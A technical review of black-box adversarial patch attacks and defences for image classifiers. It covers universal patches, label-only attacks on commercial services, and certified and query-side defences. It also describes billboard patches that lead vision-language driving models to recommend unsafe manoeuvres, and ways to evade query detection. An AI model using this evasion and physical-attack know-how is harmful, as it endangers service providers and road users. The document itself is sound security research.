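The attacks described so far fit a pattern and a position to one photograph. A universal patch has to work on photographs the attacker has never submitted, in places the attacker didn't pick. Random search can find such patches with roughly 100 times the effort of attacking a single image, but the results vary widely. When Croce and colleagues pasted targeted 50 × 50 patches at random positions on new photographs, VGG gave the chosen wrong label 70.8% of the time and ResNet did so 30.4% of the time.

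### Thirty images instead of one

The universal attack keeps the update rule of Patch-RS, which repaints a random square and keeps the change if the loss falls. The main difference is the loss. The attacker takes 30 training images, pastes the same patch $p$ into each at a random position, and adds up the cross-entropy losses for the target class $t$:

$$L(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{30} L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x_i'(p)),\,t\big)$$

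Here $x_i'(p)$ is the $i$-th image with the patch in it. The attacker no longer searches for good positions, so every iteration optimizes the patch's pixels.

The attacker may keep an update even if it makes the patch worse on some of the images. Suppose an update lowers the loss by 0.1 on 20 images and raises it by 0.15 on the other 10. The total loss falls by 0.5, so the attacker keeps the update.

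The sum also gives a lot of weight to images on which the patch is far from working. Raising the target's probability from 0.01% to 0.1% on one image lowers the loss by 2.3, although the label stays the same. Raising it from 40% to 60% on another image lowers the loss by only 0.4, but may change the label. The loss can therefore fall for a long time without the patch fooling the classifier on any more images.

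If the attacker used the same 30 images and positions throughout, the patch would overfit to them. A change with no average effect still lowers the loss on a particular batch about half the time, so the attacker would keep many changes that don't help on other images. To limit overfitting, Croce and colleagues draw new images and positions every 10,000 iterations, so a search of 100,000 iterations uses ten batches, or at most 300 different images.

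The first batch probably matters most. If the squares shrink on the same schedule as in the image-specific attack, stretched to 100,000 iterations, they start about 11 pixels wide and shrink to about 2 pixels by the second batch. The attacker would then set the patch's coarse layout on the first 30 images and use the other nine batches for fine detail. Drawing new images more often at the start might give a better layout, but the paper doesn't test this.

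### 100,000 queries or 3 million?

The main text of the Sparse-RS paper gives the universal attack a total budget of 100,000 queries. The appendix describes 100,000 iterations of 30 classifier queries each, or 3 million in total, so the main text evidently counts a whole batch as one query. For ZO-AdaMM, a gradient-estimation attack that tries ten altered patches per step, the appendix uses the same unit and counts each patch as one query.

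This doesn't make the comparison between universal attacks unfair, because all the search methods get the same budget in the same unit. But the budget for a universal patch is 3 million queries, 60 times the 50,000 allowed for a targeted image-specific patch. Reading the 100,000 as queries would make it look only twice as large. An attacker who can submit ten images per second would need about three and a half days for 3 million queries, compared with under three hours for 100,000.

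### When does a universal patch become cheaper?

Once a search has found a universal patch, applying it to another image requires no more queries, whereas an image-specific attack needs a new search for each image. If finding the universal patch takes $Q$ queries and an image-specific attack takes $\bar q$ on average, the two methods have used the same number of queries after $Q/\bar q$ images.

The two kinds of patch also succeed at different rates, $s_u$ for universal and $s_i$ for image-specific. The cost per fooled image is equal after

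$$n=\frac{Q}{\bar q}\cdot\frac{s_i}{s_u}$$

images. With the results for targeted attacks by Patch-RS, this gives:

| | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean queries per image-specific attack | 22,912 | 30,290 |
| Success rate, image-specific | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| Success rate, universal | 70.8% | 30.4% |
| Images until the total cost is equal | about 131 | about 99 |
| Images until the cost per fooled image is equal | about 135 | about 181 |

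The universal patch is therefore the better choice for an attacker who wants the same wrong label on a few hundred photographs, but not for one who wants it on only 50. The exact thresholds are uncertain because the tasks differ. The universal patch covers 2,500 pixels and the image-specific one 1,600. A 50 × 50 image-specific patch would probably need fewer queries, which would raise the thresholds. The universal patch also had to work at random positions, while the image-specific attack could search for a good one. Removing that difference would probably lower the thresholds.

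The table's comparison also holds only if the attacker wants a single target class. Every further target requires another universal patch and another 3 million queries, whereas the image-specific attacks already used a random target for each image. An attacker who accepts any wrong label can use the untargeted attack, which takes far fewer queries per image. Compared with that attack, the universal patch uses fewer queries in total only after about 1,390 images on VGG and 1,070 on ResNet.

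An attacker who can still query the classifier may fool it on more images by trying a finished patch in several positions. If the patch worked in 30.4% of positions on every image, three random tries would fool ResNet on about 66% of images. Some images almost certainly have more working positions than others, which would make the true figure lower, but three queries are still few compared with 30,000.

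Someone who prints a patch as a sticker can't optimize it again for each photograph that a stranger takes. Image-specific patches are therefore often not an option, regardless of how much search each kind of patch requires.

### Results on two networks

Croce and colleagues made patches for ten randomly chosen target classes. They tested each patch on 500 images at 100 random positions per image, or 50,000 placements, and counted how often the classifier gave the target label. The random-search attacks ran with three seeds:

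| Attack | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | 70.8% | 30.4% |
| Square Attack for the pixels | 72.9% | 29.6% |
| SignHunter for the pixels | 63.9% | 13.8% |
| ZO-AdaMM (estimated gradients) | 45.8% | 6.0% |
| Projected gradient descent with estimated gradients | 35.1% | 15.5% |
| Transfer from the other network, best result | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| White-box attack on the same network | 99.6% | 94.9% |

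There is no reason to prefer Patch-RS to the Square Attack version here. They differ by about 2 percentage points on VGG and 1 on ResNet, while the standard deviation between seeds is as high as 3.6 points on VGG and 8.0 on ResNet. Both perform much better than transfer and the attacks that estimate gradients.

The ResNet results, which appear only in the appendix, are much weaker. A white-box attack found patches of the same size that worked in 94.9% of placements, so good patches existed and random search missed most of them. The white-box attack took 1,000 steps on 200 training images, with new positions at every step, for a total of 200,000 gradient calculations. Random search scored 15 times as many images.

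A universal frame always sits around the edge of the picture, whereas the patch is placed at random positions. With a frame six pixels wide, Frame-RS succeeded on 65.3% of images on ResNet and 55.5% on VGG, which is better than the patch on ResNet and worse on VGG. The frame has about twice as many pixels as the patch, so the gain on ResNet can't be attributed to the fixed position alone. Still, random positions plausibly make the search harder, because the same pixel can help in one position and hurt in another, and these effects partly cancel when the attacker adds up the losses.

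### From colobus to digital clock

The averages hide enormous differences between target classes. These are the results for Patch-RS, with the standard deviation over the three seeds:

| Target class | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Digital clock | 97.0% ± 0.5 | 92.5% ± 1.3 |
| Rottweiler | 83.4% ± 3.9 | 44.4% ± 29.3 |
| Slug | 68.1% ± 4.8 | 44.2% ± 10.7 |
| Bluetick (a hound) | 85.0% ± 2.4 | 40.9% ± 19.5 |
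| Whippet | 52.7% ± 6.0 | 35.4% ± 24.0 |
| Waffle iron | 74.7% ± 3.7 | 18.6% ± 4.9 |
| Polecat | 47.1% ± 32.3 | 15.0% ± 9.7 |
| Lakeland terrier | 76.1% ± 9.7 | 12.2% ± 14.8 |
| Butcher shop | 44.1% ± 31.1 | 1.0% ± 0.5 |
| Colobus (a monkey) | 80.1% ± 4.7 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |

On ResNet, the digital clock accounts for nearly a third of the average, and the mean over the other nine classes is 23.5%. With only ten classes, a different random choice of classes could easily have moved the average by 10 percentage points.

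With colobus as the target, Patch-RS failed on ResNet with all three seeds, and the versions with the Square Attack and SignHunter also scored 0.0%. Colobus isn't a hard target in general, since the same attack reached 80.1% on VGG. It was also possible on ResNet, assuming that the white-box test used the same ten classes, because an average of 94.9% over ten classes means that each one reached at least 49%. Similarly, the patch for butcher shop almost never worked on ResNet, but a frame for that class worked on 91.6% of images.

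For other classes, the result depends largely on chance. For the butcher shop class on VGG, the mean was 44.1% with a standard deviation of 31.1, which could come from one run that failed completely and two that reached about 66%. An attacker can detect a failed run with 1,000 queries by testing the patch on 1,000 new placements, but repeating the run takes another 3 million.

### Universal patches from labels alone

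In *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, Tao, An and colleagues (2023) made universal patches without using any confidence scores. Their attack, HARDBEAT, uses 100 sample images and up to 50,000 queries, or up to 25,000 on a traffic-sign dataset. The task is easier than the one on ImageNet because the images are small, the patch is 7 × 7 pixels (4.79% of the image), and it only has to make the model classify images of one particular class as one other class.

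Tao and colleagues considered a genetic algorithm, which would use earlier results, but objected that each generation needs many queries to test new candidates, many of which are too poor to keep. This problem is worse for universal patches. If testing one candidate on 100 images takes 100 queries, the budget of 50,000 queries allows 500 candidates, or 25 generations of 20.

HARDBEAT first tries random patterns in random positions and keeps the most promising position. It then makes small random changes to the patch to estimate which direction of change would give more images the target label. At some steps it returns to one of its four best earlier patches, and it may blend that patch with a similar one that also did well.

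The researchers ran the attacks on all 90 ordered pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They also adapted Sparse-RS to work from labels. The table shows how many pairs exceeded a given success rate on ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: above 50% | CIFAR-10: above 90% | SVHN: above 50% | SVHN: above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
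| HARDBEAT | 25 | 7 | 34 | 4 |
| Sparse-RS, labels only | 9 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The genetic algorithm and random search both do badly, and neither is better on both collections. The appendix omits the details of the genetic algorithm, so it is hard to judge how much tuning it better would have helped.

Another test suggests that recombination can help. HARDBEAT blends two earlier patches, which is a form of recombination, and when Tao and colleagues removed this step, the number of CIFAR-10 pairs above 50% fell from 25 to 14. Their criticism therefore applies more to large generations with many wasted candidates than to combining good candidates.

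HARDBEAT still fails on most pairs. On some of them, none of its random changes produces the target label, so the attack has no information about which direction to search. Scores would help here, although the colobus result shows that they aren't always enough.

Tao and colleagues also tested HARDBEAT on two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai. They uploaded SVHN to each service, trained a classifier there and attacked it through the prediction interface, using ten sample images and only 240 queries per patch. Averaged over ten class pairs, the patches succeeded on 74% of test images on both services. HSJA, an earlier label-only attack that they adapted to patches, reached 60% on Azure and 53% on Clarifai.

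This shows that the attack works through a real interface, but the classifiers were the researchers' own. The pairs were probably also among the easier ones. On the researchers' local SVHN classifier, HARDBEAT exceeded 70% on only 14 of 90 pairs, even with 50,000 queries. The paper doesn't explain how they chose the ten pairs for each service.

### Neighbouring work up to 2026

No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat or improve on the ImageNet experiment by Croce and colleagues, so their 2020 results remain the main evidence on score-based universal patches. Several other papers come close in some respects.

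*A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (2020) uses differential evolution to find a universal attack, a small set of pixel changes that fools a classifier on many images. The pixels can lie anywhere in the picture, so they don't form a patch. *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (2024) describes universal attacks on object detectors without access to the model as still unexplored. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* optimizes a separate patch for each image and mentions universal patches mainly as an option for attackers who have gradients.

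*VisualJevBench* (2026) extends image-specific attacks on visual decision models to many images in much the same way as Croce and colleagues. It tests each candidate configuration on all the training images, picks the one with the highest average success rate and uses it on new images without further search. Because it selects by success rate, an attack that nearly succeeds on an image counts the same as one that fails completely.

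The closest recent attack using a single shared patch is in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which targets models that describe infrared images and answer questions about them. The patch is a grid of curved lines, and differential evolution chooses which cells to draw and how far each line bends. A 4 × 4 grid, for example, would need 56 numbers, compared with 7,500 colour values for a 50 × 50 patch. But the search uses the model's image-encoder features, which most commercial services don't return. Hu and colleagues say that this gives the attacker more than output-only access would, and they leave an output-only attack to future work.

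## Do defences and restricted access raise the cost?

Most of the attacks so far queried an undefended classifier that returned exact scores as often as the attacker liked. The most familiar defence, training a classifier on slightly altered images, doesn't seem to make patches harder to find. Some more effective defences guarantee that no patch up to a certain size can change the label, and others interfere with the queries or scores that a search depends on.

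### Three defended classifiers

Williams and Li ran CamoPatch and five other attacks on two adversarially trained networks and on a BagNet protected by a defence called PatchGuard. The patch size and query budget were the same as in their tests on undefended classifiers. These are the after-attack accuracies, with the standard ResNet-50 for comparison:

| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 | BagNet with PatchGuard |
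|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamoPatch | 10.0% | 6.0% | 13.0% | 3.2% |
| Patch-RS | 15.9% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| Single-colour rectangles | 27.9% | 24.8% | 36.9% | 57.9% |
| Adv-watermark | 35.0% | 44.0% | 52.0% | 42.0% |
| TPA | 39.0% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 32.9% |
| LOAP with estimated gradients | 48.0% | 48.9% | 38.9% | 72.8% |

Four of the six attacks, including the two strongest, succeeded more often on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on the standard one. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 64.0%. Across all images, including those each network misclassified before the attack, CamoPatch would leave the standard network correct on about 7.6% and the adversarially trained one on about 3.8%.

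The WideResNet was harder to attack, and because both networks had the same kind of training, Williams and Li suggest that its architecture is inherently more robust. They didn't test a standard WideResNet, however, so their experiment can't show whether the training helped or hurt that network.

Adversarial training made the patches harder to hide. CamoPatch's patches were an average distance of 0.15 from the photograph on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 0.08 on the standard one. The training may also have delayed the first success, but the results don't show whether it did, because every attack used its full budget.

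### Why training on faint changes doesn't stop a patch

Ordinary adversarial training looks for network weights $\phi$ that keep the loss low even when someone alters each training image in the worst permitted way:

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\phi(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss, which is high when the network is wrong, and no colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 4/255, a common limit for ImageNet, the training covers faint changes to all 150,528 colour values. A 40 × 40 patch changes only 4,800 of them, but each can change by up to 1, about 64 times the limit.

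An attack that changes every value in the image slightly and one that changes fewer values by more can make about the same total change. Changing every value by 4/255 adds up to 2,361. Changing 4,800 values by 0.5 each, a typical distance from a photograph's colour to a corner colour, adds up to 2,400. If the classifier were linear and equally sensitive everywhere, the two attacks would be about equally strong.

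A patch attacker has two advantages that this simple case leaves out. First, the attacker can put the whole change where the network is most sensitive, such as on a dog's head. Second, a real network is not linear over changes as large as 0.5. Training against faint changes controls the network's behaviour close to each photograph, but an image with a block of saturated colour lies far outside that region. Williams and Li similarly suggest that a patch that changes the image more makes it less like the training images.

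A defender can instead train the network on patches. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* uses LOAP to optimize both the pixels and the position of a patch on each training image. The inner maximization in adversarial training is then over patches and their positions instead of faint changes. Rao, Stutz and Schiele reported better resistance to patches on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, without the usual loss of accuracy on clean images.

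Williams and Li consider this approach effective and suggest adding camouflaged patches to the training images. They did not attack a network trained this way, so we don't know how many queries a score-based attacker would need. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *CertMask*. They group the approach with defences tested only against particular attacks, and note that such defences often fail against stronger or better-adapted ones.

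### What a certificate rules out

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the label. The proof covers every pattern in every position, so no search within that size limit can succeed on that image, however many queries the attacker makes.

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gets such a proof by limiting how many of the network's local features a patch can influence. In ResNet-50, each local feature used for the final decision depends on a region of 483 × 483 pixels, so even a small patch can influence most of the features. *PatchGuard* instead uses BagNet-17, in which each feature depends on only 17 × 17 pixels. BagNet-17 has 26 × 26 of these features, and each provides some evidence for every class.

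For each class, PatchGuard finds the square window of features with the most evidence, deletes it and adds up the rest. It then predicts the class with the largest remaining total. The window is as large as the block of features that a patch could corrupt.

This limits what a patch can do for a wrong class. Let $t$ be the evidence for that class outside the patch's window, and $e$ the evidence that the patch creates inside it. The defence deletes the window with the most evidence, $e'$, which is at least $e$. What remains is

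$$t+e-e'\le t$$

so the attacker gains nothing by raising $e$. For the true class, the worst the patch can do is wipe out the evidence in its own window, after which the defence also deletes an innocent one. If the true class still beats every other class for every possible patch position, the image has a certificate.

Here is an invented example with five features in a row:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
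|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana (true) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Lemon | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a patch can corrupt one feature. If it removes feature 1, banana's score falls to 10. The defence then deletes a feature worth 3, which leaves 7, while lemon can score at most 5. The other positions are no better for the attacker, so the image is certified.

If a patch can corrupt two neighbouring features, it can erase features 1 and 2, and the defence then deletes 3 and 4. Banana has 2 units of evidence left and lemon may have 3, so the defence can't issue a certificate. This doesn't prove that a working patch exists, because there may be no real pattern that produces exactly the evidence the worst case assumes.

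### Was PatchGuard set up for a patch this large?

CamoPatch's 3.2% on PatchGuard looks like a broken proof, but the patch was probably larger than the defence allowed for. For a patch of side $p$, features that each see $r$ pixels and a spacing of $s$ pixels between features, the window must be

$$\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

features wide. BagNet-17 has $r=17$ and $s=8$. This gives the following windows for the three patch sizes that Xiang and colleagues tested on ImageNet:

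| Planned patch | Window | Largest patch it covers | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the image | 5 × 5 | 24 × 24 | 55.1% | 32.3% | 59% |
| 2% | 6 × 6 | 32 × 32 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 48% |
| 3% | 7 × 7 | 40 × 40 | 54.1% | 19.7% | 36% |

Certified accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate. The last column is certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is comparable with an after-attack accuracy.

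The 3% window exactly covers a 40 × 40 patch. With that window, any attack should have left about 36% of the images correctly classified, give or take a few points depending on the images chosen. CamoPatch left 3.2% correctly classified, so Williams and Li almost certainly used a smaller window. They list a clean accuracy of 55.1%, which matches the setting for 1% patches. The window in that setting deletes 25 features, but a 40 × 40 patch can corrupt 49, so at least 24 corrupted features could still affect the result.

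This explanation is an inference. Williams and Li say they used the original implementation, but they call the network BagNet9, whereas Xiang and colleagues' ImageNet results are for BagNet-17. The change of network can't easily explain the result, because a 3% window for BagNet-9 also covers a 40 × 40 patch, and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet that network certified only 3 percentage points fewer images than BagNet-17. The 3.2% is therefore probably the result of attacking a defence with a patch nearly three times the area it was built for.

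Even so, PatchGuard hindered some of the attacks. It still classified 57.9% of images correctly under the rectangle attack, about twice as many as ResNet-50 did. A plain rectangle hides evidence but creates little, and BagNet can usually classify the image from the rest of the picture. LOAP with estimated gradients also did much worse against PatchGuard than against the other classifiers, perhaps because the deleted window jumps as the patch changes, which makes the gradients less informative.

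### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Newer defences certify far more images. Many build on PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), which covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that any patch of the planned size fits inside at least one. PatchCleanser certifies an image if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks.

To see why this is enough, suppose mask $M$ covers the attacker's patch. The masked image is then the same as it would be without the patch, so the classifier gives the right label, and still does when the defence adds any second mask. Under another mask, the patch may still be visible and produce a wrong label, but adding $M$ hides the patch and restores the right label. The defence accepts a dissenting label only if no second mask changes it, so the wrong label fails this test.

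The defences below all use vision transformers except PatchGuard. The PatchCURE, VOT-CrossCert and MRCert figures come from Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, and those for PatchCleanser and CertMask from Lyu and colleagues:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 0.5% patch | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard (2020) | 54–55% | – | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
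| VOT-CrossCert | 71% | 50.9% | – | 41.2% | – |
| MRCert | 81% | 57.8% | – | 39.5% | – |
| PatchCURE | 81–82% | 63.5% | – | 53.4% | – |
| PatchCleanser | 84% | – | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| CertMask | 84–85% | – | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |

PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of all images against a patch covering 2% of the image, which is 74% of the images it classifies correctly. An attack with one patch of that size can therefore fool it on at most 26% of the correctly classified images. In Williams and Li's test, Patch-RS fooled an undefended vision transformer on 81% of images, though with a larger patch covering 3.2% of the image.

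CertMask's higher figures need an independent check. The defence uses only one round of masks, arranged so that exactly $k$ of them cover any patch, with $k=6$ in the main tests. If the model's predictions on the masked images differ and some label appears exactly $k$ times, the defence returns that label. Suppose there are 24 masks, and the attacker finds a patch that makes the model predict "lemon" on six of the 18 images where the patch is still visible. The model predicts the correct label, "banana", on the remaining 18 of the 24 images, including the six where a mask hides the patch. Only "lemon" appears exactly six times, so the rule as written returns the wrong label. The paper's proof that the masks cover every patch is therefore not enough to show that the vote returns the correct label.

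A certificate for one square patch also doesn't cover attacks that spread their changes, such as STROKE and IMPACT. Defending against two patches is much harder. MRCert can certify an image against two patches if it passes a stricter test, which requires the right label under every combination of four masks. On ImageNet, 38.7% of images pass this test for patches 16 pixels wide and 15.6% for patches 32 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor VOT-CrossCert can certify any image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or more.

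A defence may still recover the right label without a certificate. Zhou and colleagues patched 500 images with an existing attack. With 32-pixel patches, the undefended network classified none correctly, while PatchCURE classified 62.2% correctly and MRCert 49.0%. These results are for one attack and may not hold for others.

Certification also needs a network that can classify masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images on two normally trained networks. After training with masks, the figures rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. Before that training, PatchCleanser slightly lowered accuracy under attack compared with no defence, because the networks misclassified the masked signs. Certifying one sign takes 666 passes through the network, which matches 36 masks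 applied singly and in all 630 pairs, so much of the computation shifts to the defender.

Some defences give weaker guarantees so that they can cover more images. A certified detector guarantees a warning but not the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that its detector can certify almost all correctly classified ImageNet images against patches 32 pixels wide. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) studies certificates that keep the true label among the top $k$, so another label can come first when $k>1$. Its method still certifies 29.9% to 57.3% of images in tests with patches 96 pixels wide.

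### Disturbing the search itself

A provider who runs a classifier as a service can also make the search harder without changing the classifier. The provider can watch for suspicious queries, add noise to the scores, or round or hide them. Neither Croce and colleagues nor Williams and Li tested Patch-RS or CamoPatch against such measures, and few studies seem to have measured their effect on patch attacks. The figures below are calculations, not experimental results.

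Query detection works because a search keeps submitting nearly the same picture. With a 20 × 20 patch, any two queries in one attack differ in at most 800 of the 50,176 pixels, or 1.6%. After query 1,000, when Patch-RS repaints squares of at most 2 × 2 pixels, two consecutive pixel updates differ in at most eight pixels. A provider could store a short fingerprint of each query, compare new queries with old ones and block an account that sends too many close matches. Blocking after 50 matches would stop a typical untargeted attack long before the median of about 430 queries.

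A universal attack is less obvious because it alternates between 30 photographs, but it reuses the same 30 for 10,000 iterations. Attackers can make their queries look less alike or spread them over several accounts, though this is likely to make the search slower or more expensive. Honest users also send similar pictures, such as frames from a video, which makes attacks harder for the provider to identify.

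Noise disturbs the comparison between the old patch and the new one. Suppose each returned margin contains random normal noise with standard deviation $\tau$, and a new patch is truly better by $d$. If the attacker queries both patches $r$ times and compares the averages, the chance of choosing the better one is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac r2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d=0.02$ and $\tau=0.05$, one query each gives a 61% chance, not much better than tossing a coin. Raising it to 85% takes 13 queries each, or 26 per comparison instead of one. An attack with 429 comparisons would then need over 11,000 queries, although the large improvements early on would need less averaging.

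Random search usually saves queries by storing the current patch's loss instead of measuring it again, but this is risky when the measurements are noisy. The attacker keeps whichever patch has given the lowest reading, and that reading is probably below the patch's true loss. The lowest of 100 readings from equally good patches is about $2.5\tau$ too low on average. Slightly better patches will then look worse, and the search can stall until the attacker measures the current patch again.

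Too much noise can also give honest users a wrong label. *Random Logit Scaling* avoids this by multiplying all the logits by the same random positive factor, so the top class stays the same. The scaling can still mislead the search. If a new patch cuts the margin from 1.00 to 0.95, but the factors are 0.9 for the old patch and 1.1 for the new one, the attacker sees a rise from 0.90 to 1.05 and rejects the improvement. The attacker can still tell when a patch succeeds, because the label changes when the margin becomes negative.

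Rounding hides small improvements from the attacker. With two decimals, the leading probability in the earlier two-class example stays at 1.00 as long as the logits are at least 5.3 apart. If they start 8 apart, the attacker sees no change until a single proposal closes the gap by 2.7. With three decimals, closing it by 0.4 is enough. Rounding especially hinders Patch-RS because its code rejects ties, so it keeps returning to the same starting patch. An attacker could accept ties and let the patch drift, but the search would have no direction until the reported score changed.

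Hiding scores leaves the search with almost no way to compare candidate patches. If the provider still shows the top label's probability, an untargeted attack can minimize it, as STROKE does. If the provider shows only the label, the attacker needs a different method, such as the label-only attack that worked on two commercial services.

All these measures work only if the provider controls access to the model. Someone with their own copy can query it as often as they like and read the exact scores. If they can also read the weights, a gradient attack would usually work better.

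### From pasted pixels to printed ones

The ImageNet benchmarks make the attack easier in other ways. They allow thousands of queries on one unchanging photograph, although Williams and Li acknowledge that a practical budget may be much lower. They also let the attacker paste the patch directly into the 224 × 224 image that the classifier receives, so no camera, file compression or resizing alters the chosen colour and position of each pixel.

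A printed patch loses some of this precision. If the camera moves twice as far away, a patch that was 20 pixels wide becomes about 10 pixels wide. Each pixel in the new picture then blends four of the old ones, so neighbouring red, green, blue and black pixels become one dark grey pixel. This blending would erase most of the single-pixel changes that Patch-RS makes after query 2,000. Printers also can't reproduce every saturated screen colour, and shadows change the colours further.

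Viewpoint also affects the patch's position. In an image-specific attack, a patch may work 30 pixels to the left of a dog's ear, but that offset changes when the dog or the camera moves. A physical attacker may also have only a few places to put the patch, such as a wall or a sign.

One remedy is to optimize the average loss over many simulated views, as Brown and colleagues did for their sticker. A score-based attacker needs a separate query for each view, so with five views per candidate, a budget of 10,000 queries allows 2,000 candidates. Averaging over views also makes the patch less specialized, as the results for universal patches showed.

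### Billboards and driving models

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* tested patches from changing viewpoints in a driving simulator against three vision-language models, which take a road scene as input and respond in text. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car while the patch fills a 1-metre-square advertisement on a bus shelter. In the other, a 2 × 1 metre patch on a highway billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

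The models return sentences instead of class scores, so the attackers measured how close each answer was to the one they wanted. At the crosswalk, the desired answer told the driver to accelerate because the road was clear. A separate text model converts the actual and desired answers into lists of numbers, $\mathbf e_{\text{gen}}$ and $\mathbf e_{\text{target}}$, and the loss is

$$L=1-\frac{\mathbf e_{\text{gen}}\cdot\mathbf e_{\text{target}}}{\|\mathbf e_{\text{gen}}\|\,\|\mathbf e_{\text{target}}\|}$$

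The distance between the two lists is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Hiding the class scores may therefore not be enough to stop a score-based search, because the attacker can tell from a detailed answer that a patch has brought the model closer to the goal. Text gives a coarser signal than scores, though, since two slightly different patches may produce the same sentence.

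The search uses the natural evolution strategy described earlier, and the paper reports that it takes about 6,000 queries per patch. But the search also averages the loss over five views of each candidate, altered by small shifts and changes in brightness and contrast. If each view needed its own query, the total was about 30,000 per patch.

The share of video frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action was:

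| Model | Crosswalk | Highway | Both | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 3.8% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 5.1% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% | 6.3% |

The attack worked best when the car was 10 to 25 metres from the patch and failed beyond about 30 metres. Its effect lasted for an average of 6 to 8 consecutive frames, spaced half a second apart, so a defence that required agreement over three to five frames wouldn't have stopped it. At the crosswalk, the share of Dolphins' descriptions that mentioned the pedestrian fell from 92.3% to 21.2%.

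It is less clear how much of this came from the search. The bus-shelter patch has 512 × 512 pixels, but at 10 metres it fills only 5% to 7% of the camera image's width. If Dolphins shrinks the whole frame to its input size of 336 × 336, the patch becomes about 17 to 24 pixels wide and 30 to 42 high. Each remaining pixel then averages several hundred patch pixels, which would cancel most of the random noise that the evolution strategy uses to explore. Many of the paired tests could have produced the same answer, and so would not have shown how to change the patch.

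The paper gives only the baseline rate of unsafe answers for comparison. A test with a panel of unoptimized noise would have been useful too. The paper's description of the search names only Dolphins as the model queried. If the attackers used the patches from that search on all three models, the results for OmniDrive and LeapVAD measure how well the patches transfer, not how well a direct search against those models works.

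To make the patches printable, the researchers kept the colour values between 0 and 255 and lightly penalized sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Neither step guarantees that a printer can reproduce the colours, and the researchers didn't print a patch or show one to a real camera. They leave tests with physical displays on a closed course to future work.
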